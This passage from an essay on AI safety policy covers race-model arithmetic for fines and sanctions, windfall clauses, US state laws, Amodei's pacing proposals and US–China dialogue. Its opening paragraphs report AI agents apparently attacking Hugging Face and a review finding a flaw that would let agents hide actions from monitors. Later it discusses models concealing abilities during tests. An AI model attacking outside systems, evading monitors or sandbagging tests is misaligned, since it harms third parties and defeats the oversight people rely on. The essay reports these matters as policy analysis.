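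The quick repairs may add to the disagreement. Each pause ended with better security, and a developer may conclude that the danger has fallen as much as the number of incidents. A better sandbox makes it harder for a model to act on a bad goal, though it does not align the model, and it may also prevent the small incidents that would have warned people about the goal.

Some of the incidents of 2026 came to light slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably carried it out until the 20th, nine days after the attack began. Anthropic's first breach happened in April, and the company disclosed it at the end of July. OpenAI began reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face incident, and the review found most of the cases it later reported to more than 100 organisations. In the meantime, the developers had kept training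 and releasing models without knowing how many such incidents their systems had already caused.

Finding such behaviour may also become harder. OpenAI says its models have become more difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it wants the first threshold in any shared standard to focus on this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

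## Whether mandates and agreements can hold when safety is expensive

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and each company decided when to end its own. A mandate would remove that choice. While a mandate holds, every developer has to take the same safety measure, so nobody falls behind by taking it, and its cost should no longer affect the race. But that cost affects how hard the mandate is to pass, enforce and keep in place.

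### How large the penalty has to be

In the example of two developers whose safety measure costs 10, a developer gains 4 by skipping it. A fine of more than 4 makes both comply, which leaves each better off, at −10 instead of −12. If the measure costs 20, the fine has to exceed 14, so doubling the cost more than triples the necessary fine. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fines have to exceed 8 and 28, respectively.

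The race model of Han and colleagues gives a similar result. In one round, leaving out the final prize, a developer that skips safety gains

c + b(s − 1) / (2(s + 1)),

where c is the cost of safety, b is the benefit the two developers share in each round, and s is the speed advantage. The gain is the same whatever the rival does. With a b of 4 and an s of 1.5, it is 1.4 when safety costs 1 and 2.4 when safety costs 2. The necessary fine therefore rises one for one with the cost.

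The prize makes the fine much larger. In a race with a prize worth 100 a stage and a 70% chance that an unsafe developer loses everything, these are the fines per stage that would cancel the gain from skipping safety:

| Speed advantage | Fine needed if the rival is safe | Fine needed if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 40 | 46 |

Two safe developers earn 51 a stage, so the largest of these fines would take most of an honest developer's earnings. When the speed advantage is 2, a fine of 10 is enough to keep two safe developers safe, but it takes a fine of 30 to make one developer become safe before the other. The table assumes that a developer pays even if its system fails. If a disaster leaves nothing to collect, the fines have to be more than three times as large, because an unsafe developer survives only 30% of the time.

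### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Without a government, developers might try to punish each other. They could report a reckless rival to the press or refuse to share knowledge with it. Han and colleagues studied developers that always play safe and slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, even though this slows them down too.

They found that if the sanction is strong enough to stop both developers completely, safe play can spread throughout the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over without sanctions. Weaker sanctions may achieve nothing. Suppose the unsafe developer moves at speed 2 and the safe one at speed 1, and the sanction slows each by 1. In a race of 100 stages, the unsafe developer needs 99 rounds instead of 50, but it still wins because the safe one has stopped.

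By the same formulas, a sanction has to remove about 1.4 units of speed before safe play spreads, or about 2.9 if the speed advantage is 3. A careful developer moves at a speed of 1, so if punishing a rival slowed it by the same amount, it would undo some of its own progress. Few companies would do that, but a government can impose the same loss on the rival without being in the race.

Han and colleagues also found that excessive sanctions can hold back innovation. Rewards for safe developers avoid this drawback, and in several scenarios they speed up development while keeping it safe. But costlier safety also requires larger rewards. In the example, rewards would have to make safe developers about 1.8 times as fast as usual when the speed advantage is 2, and 2.7 times as fast when it is 3.

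SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would reward developers for having their AI systems certified by state-approved private bodies. Developers of certified systems would have a defence in lawsuits over harm. This would be valuable to a company worried about lawsuits, but would do little for one concerned about a six-month delay.

### Making the prize smaller

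A mandate can also reduce what developers gain by winning. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams trade safety for speed and the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster.

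Suppose two firms each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, so the winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing. Each firm then pledges to give half of the prize, if it wins, to causes that both value at 60% as much as money they keep. Winning is now worth 0.8, made up of 0.5 kept and 0.3 from the donations, and the loser also gets 0.3 from the donations. The loser's payoff is 37.5% of the winner's, which has the same effect on behaviour as reducing the firms' enmity from 1 to 0.625.

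| | No clause | Half the prize pledged | 79% pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, starting case | 67% | 49% | 28% |
| Chance of disaster, safety twice as expensive | 83% | 73% | 49% |

When safety becomes more expensive, firms have to pledge more of the prize to keep the risk the same. At the original cost, firms reach a 49% risk by pledging half of the prize. When safety costs twice as much, they have to pledge 79% to reach the same risk, a pledge that would have cut the risk to 28% at the original cost.

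Firms would still want the clause, and they gain more from it when safety is expensive. In the starting case, pledging half of the prize raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28. When safety costs twice as much, pledging 79% raises it from 0.08 to 0.29. Bova and colleagues find more generally that firms join more readily when the competition is more dangerous. This is evidence that harder alignment doesn't always weaken cooperation. However, costlier safety also makes a disaster more likely in this model, so firms have more to gain from any agreement that prevents one.

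The clause works only if firms care about the causes that receive the money and trust the winner to pay. They may doubt that it will, since a company that controls a transformative technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that nobody commits alone. A single competitor's refusal could then keep it from taking effect.

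### When companies want the rule

Companies influence which mandates are adopted. In the two-developer example, a rule that costs each company 10 spares each a loss of 12, so both should support it. If the safety measure costs more than 12, both companies would be better off without the rule and share an interest in defeating it. At a cost of 20, each would save money by spending less than 8 on lobbying against it, though harm to everyone else could still justify the rule. If the danger had also doubled, each company would lose 24 without the rule, and both would support it again.

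California and New York each enacted an AI safety law that was cheaper for developers than a bill the state's legislature had passed earlier, though these cases differ in other ways. California's SB 1047, passed by the legislature in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut such a model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

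OpenAI also warned that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. A company can't easily escape a rule about selling a model by moving. Rules about training or research, the most expensive kind of restraint, are easier to escape because the company can do the work in another country and then sell the results, unless governments forbid the sale.

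Leading AI companies asked for rules in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory rules, as Singh (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Developers would ask for rules if safety were still cheap enough for a common rule to benefit them all, but they might also do so to keep smaller rivals out.

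Axios expected Amodei's proposals to draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Blaze Media opinion piece *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that shared rules favour big companies, which find it easier than newcomers to pay for compliance and to shape the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of leading companies write the rules under an antitrust exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

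The size of this problem depends on the rule. A $20 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $40 billion in sales, but 20% of the revenue of one with $100 million. California and New York deal with this by putting their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With a limit on speed, the difficulty depends on which companies it slows. Slowing them all by the same proportion keeps their order unchanged, which suits the leader. Slowing only the most advanced developer lets its rivals catch up, which gives it a reason to oppose the rule.

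Even if the leaders mean well, competition law limits how far they can bind each other, because it normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wants the government to make exceptions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety.

### What inspectors would have to see

Rules also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether a developer has broken them. A testing rule concerns a finished model, and inspectors have to establish that the model on sale is the one that passed and that it didn't hide its abilities during the test. If a company skips the test altogether, the untested product on sale is evidence of the violation.

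To verify a pause, inspectors would need to know where all the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are computing, since the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training a very large model occupies many chips for weeks, so inspectors with access to a company's records could probably detect it. Smaller experiments are harder to distinguish from ordinary work, and inspecting a data centre would not reveal a researcher's idea for a better algorithm. The pause rules would also have to specify which of these activities they cover.

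A speed limit on AI that improves AI falls between the two. Inspectors would need logs showing which model did which research and when each model finished training. A developer could try to get around a waiting period by releasing many slightly improved models and claiming none was new.

In Gan's estimates, the fine needed to deter a violation depends on both the cost of the safety measure and the chance of detection. If a month of delay costs a racing lab about 2.75% of its expected value, a two-week test costs it about 1.3%, and a fine of about that size is enough if inspectors are almost certain to notice a skipped test. A six-month pause costs around 16% if each month costs the same. If inspectors have only an even chance of noticing a violation of the pause, the fine has to be about a third of the company's value.

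Amodei proposes checking companies by placing evaluators inside them, with offices, access badges and company laptops, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. Under Anthropic's contract, evaluators could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, although it could black out parts sensitive for security, legal or business reasons, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

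Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make their commitments firm and public. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a failure of self-regulation. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But aircraft need government approval, and the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so competition weakened an existing mandate.

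Checking that a pause can safely end may be harder than checking that developers are keeping to it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, relies on tests for dangerous abilities. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test, its developer stops certain work and tells the other developers, who stop related work too. They resume only after analysing the danger and putting safeguards in place. This works well when the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, because developers can build a safeguard and test it. But if the danger is that a model deceives its developers, a good result in the next test might only mean that it has become better at deceiving them. Inspectors would then have to solve part of the alignment problem to know when the pause should end.

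### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures in the version now on its website. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capability could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

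The signatories wanted governments involved because, they wrote, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation in the same terms as the race models. But John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, suggested that companies could start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He also signed because the statement creates common knowledge, which could help companies cooperate if the obstacle is a lack of trust between them.

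The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and co-founders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement commits no company to slowing down, so signing it is better evidence of what the signatories believe than of what they would give up.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes further and proposes three steps, which are evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks pacing would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He believes today's models are far more useful for this, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could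 greatly reduce the risk.

For the international step, he described four agreements and ranked them from most to least feasible. The costs and checks in this table are rough judgements about what each agreement would involve.

| Agreement | What a country gives up | What others would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on uses such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | Secret weapons programmes |
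| Testing of models before release, perhaps by a global body | Some time before each release | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Some of its fastest progress | Which models do the research, and when |
| Full pacing, or a pause | Most of its progress while it lasts | All large-scale AI development, wherever it happens |

Amodei thinks agreements become less feasible as the parties have to give up more. But they also generally get harder to verify down the list, so we can't tell from the order which of the two matters more. He thinks the speed limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. If he is right, the speed limit must come third partly because it is hard to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what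 a data centre is computing.

An agreement can be easy both to sign and to break. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years.

Harder alignment raises the cost of some agreements more than others. A ban on biological weapons costs the same however hard alignment is. Testing may take longer, but its cost is still limited. The cost of a pause has no clear limit, because it depends on how long researchers need to solve the problem. Harder alignment therefore makes a pause both more expensive and more necessary, since testing alone would not make a system safe if nobody knew how to align it.

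In November Amodei moved from principles to an outline of American legislation. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI can take over its own improvement and pace frontier development as a whole. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, but Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters as relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Reset to Zero*. The company's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposes for everyone. This fits the claim that developers will do more for safety when their rivals have to do the same, though a company might also start with a short wait for practical reasons.

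### What governments had adopted by December

The laws and agreements in force or about to take effect in December 2026 mostly required developers to disclose risks and check for them.

| Measure | What it requires | Penalty | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, though the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
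| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | No |
| US–China dialogue | A channel for reporting incidents, and further talks | None | No |

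A $3 million fine is about 40 minutes' revenue for a company with annual sales of $40 billion. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion, enough to make the company take an audit seriously but not enough to offset much delay. If the company were worth 20 times its annual revenue, a month's delay would cost it about 55% of a year's revenue at Gan's 2.75%, roughly 18 times the largest European fine. These fines were not designed to enforce a pause, and they are too small to do so.

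The power to take a model off the market is a stronger sanction, because it costs a company more when the model is worth more. A regulator doesn't have to estimate the gain from breaking the rule if it can prevent most of that gain. But the power covers only models that a company offers to others in Europe, so it doesn't reach a model that a developer uses only privately to build the next one. According to Cotton-Barratt, the safety tax is likely to be highest for this kind of automated research.

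The broadest American measure in the table is the White House accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gan's calculations suggest that audits can help even without a limit on speed, but much less than a common pace would.

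Trump had already refused to slow AI down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". On the day of the accord, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" the technology. Within a few weeks, his government accepted outside auditors and rejected a slowdown, as one would expect if agreement becomes harder as restraint becomes more expensive. But its ideological preference for light regulation, which long predates the essay, could explain both decisions.

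Laws also take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow, so he wants companies to set common standards while lawmakers work. At the end of November he was still offering what he called an early outline of legislation.

### Governments that are racing too

A government can fine its own companies but not another government. Trump's main objection to a slowdown was that the United States might lose ground to China, and Amodei partly shares that concern. According to Qubit, he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic said in September that people linked to Alibaba had tried to copy the abilities of its model Claude through 151 million exchanges.

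This limits how hard an alignment problem his plan could handle, because the lead doesn't grow when alignment is harder. If the lead is one year and safety work needs one extra year, democratic countries can wait without losing first place. If the work needs five years, they have to either reach an agreement with China or go ahead before the work is finished.

Protecting the lead may also make an agreement less likely. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's wish to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and reports that he considers a global agreement to pause unlikely. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A common speed limit makes the existing order permanent,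 which is a disadvantage for countries that are behind, as it is for companies.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Like the sanctions Han and colleagues studied, these restrictions would also hurt the country that imposes them. In Han and colleagues' model, sanctions must be larger when skipping safety brings a larger speed advantage. If alignment required a long delay, the United States would therefore have to threaten harsher restrictions and accept greater losses itself.

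The United States and China have started to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel. It doesn't require either country to slow down, and an incident channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other, as the teletype hotline between Washington and Moscow was during the Cold War. Each side could learn sooner about dangers the other has already encountered, which might change how much restraint it thinks is worthwhile.
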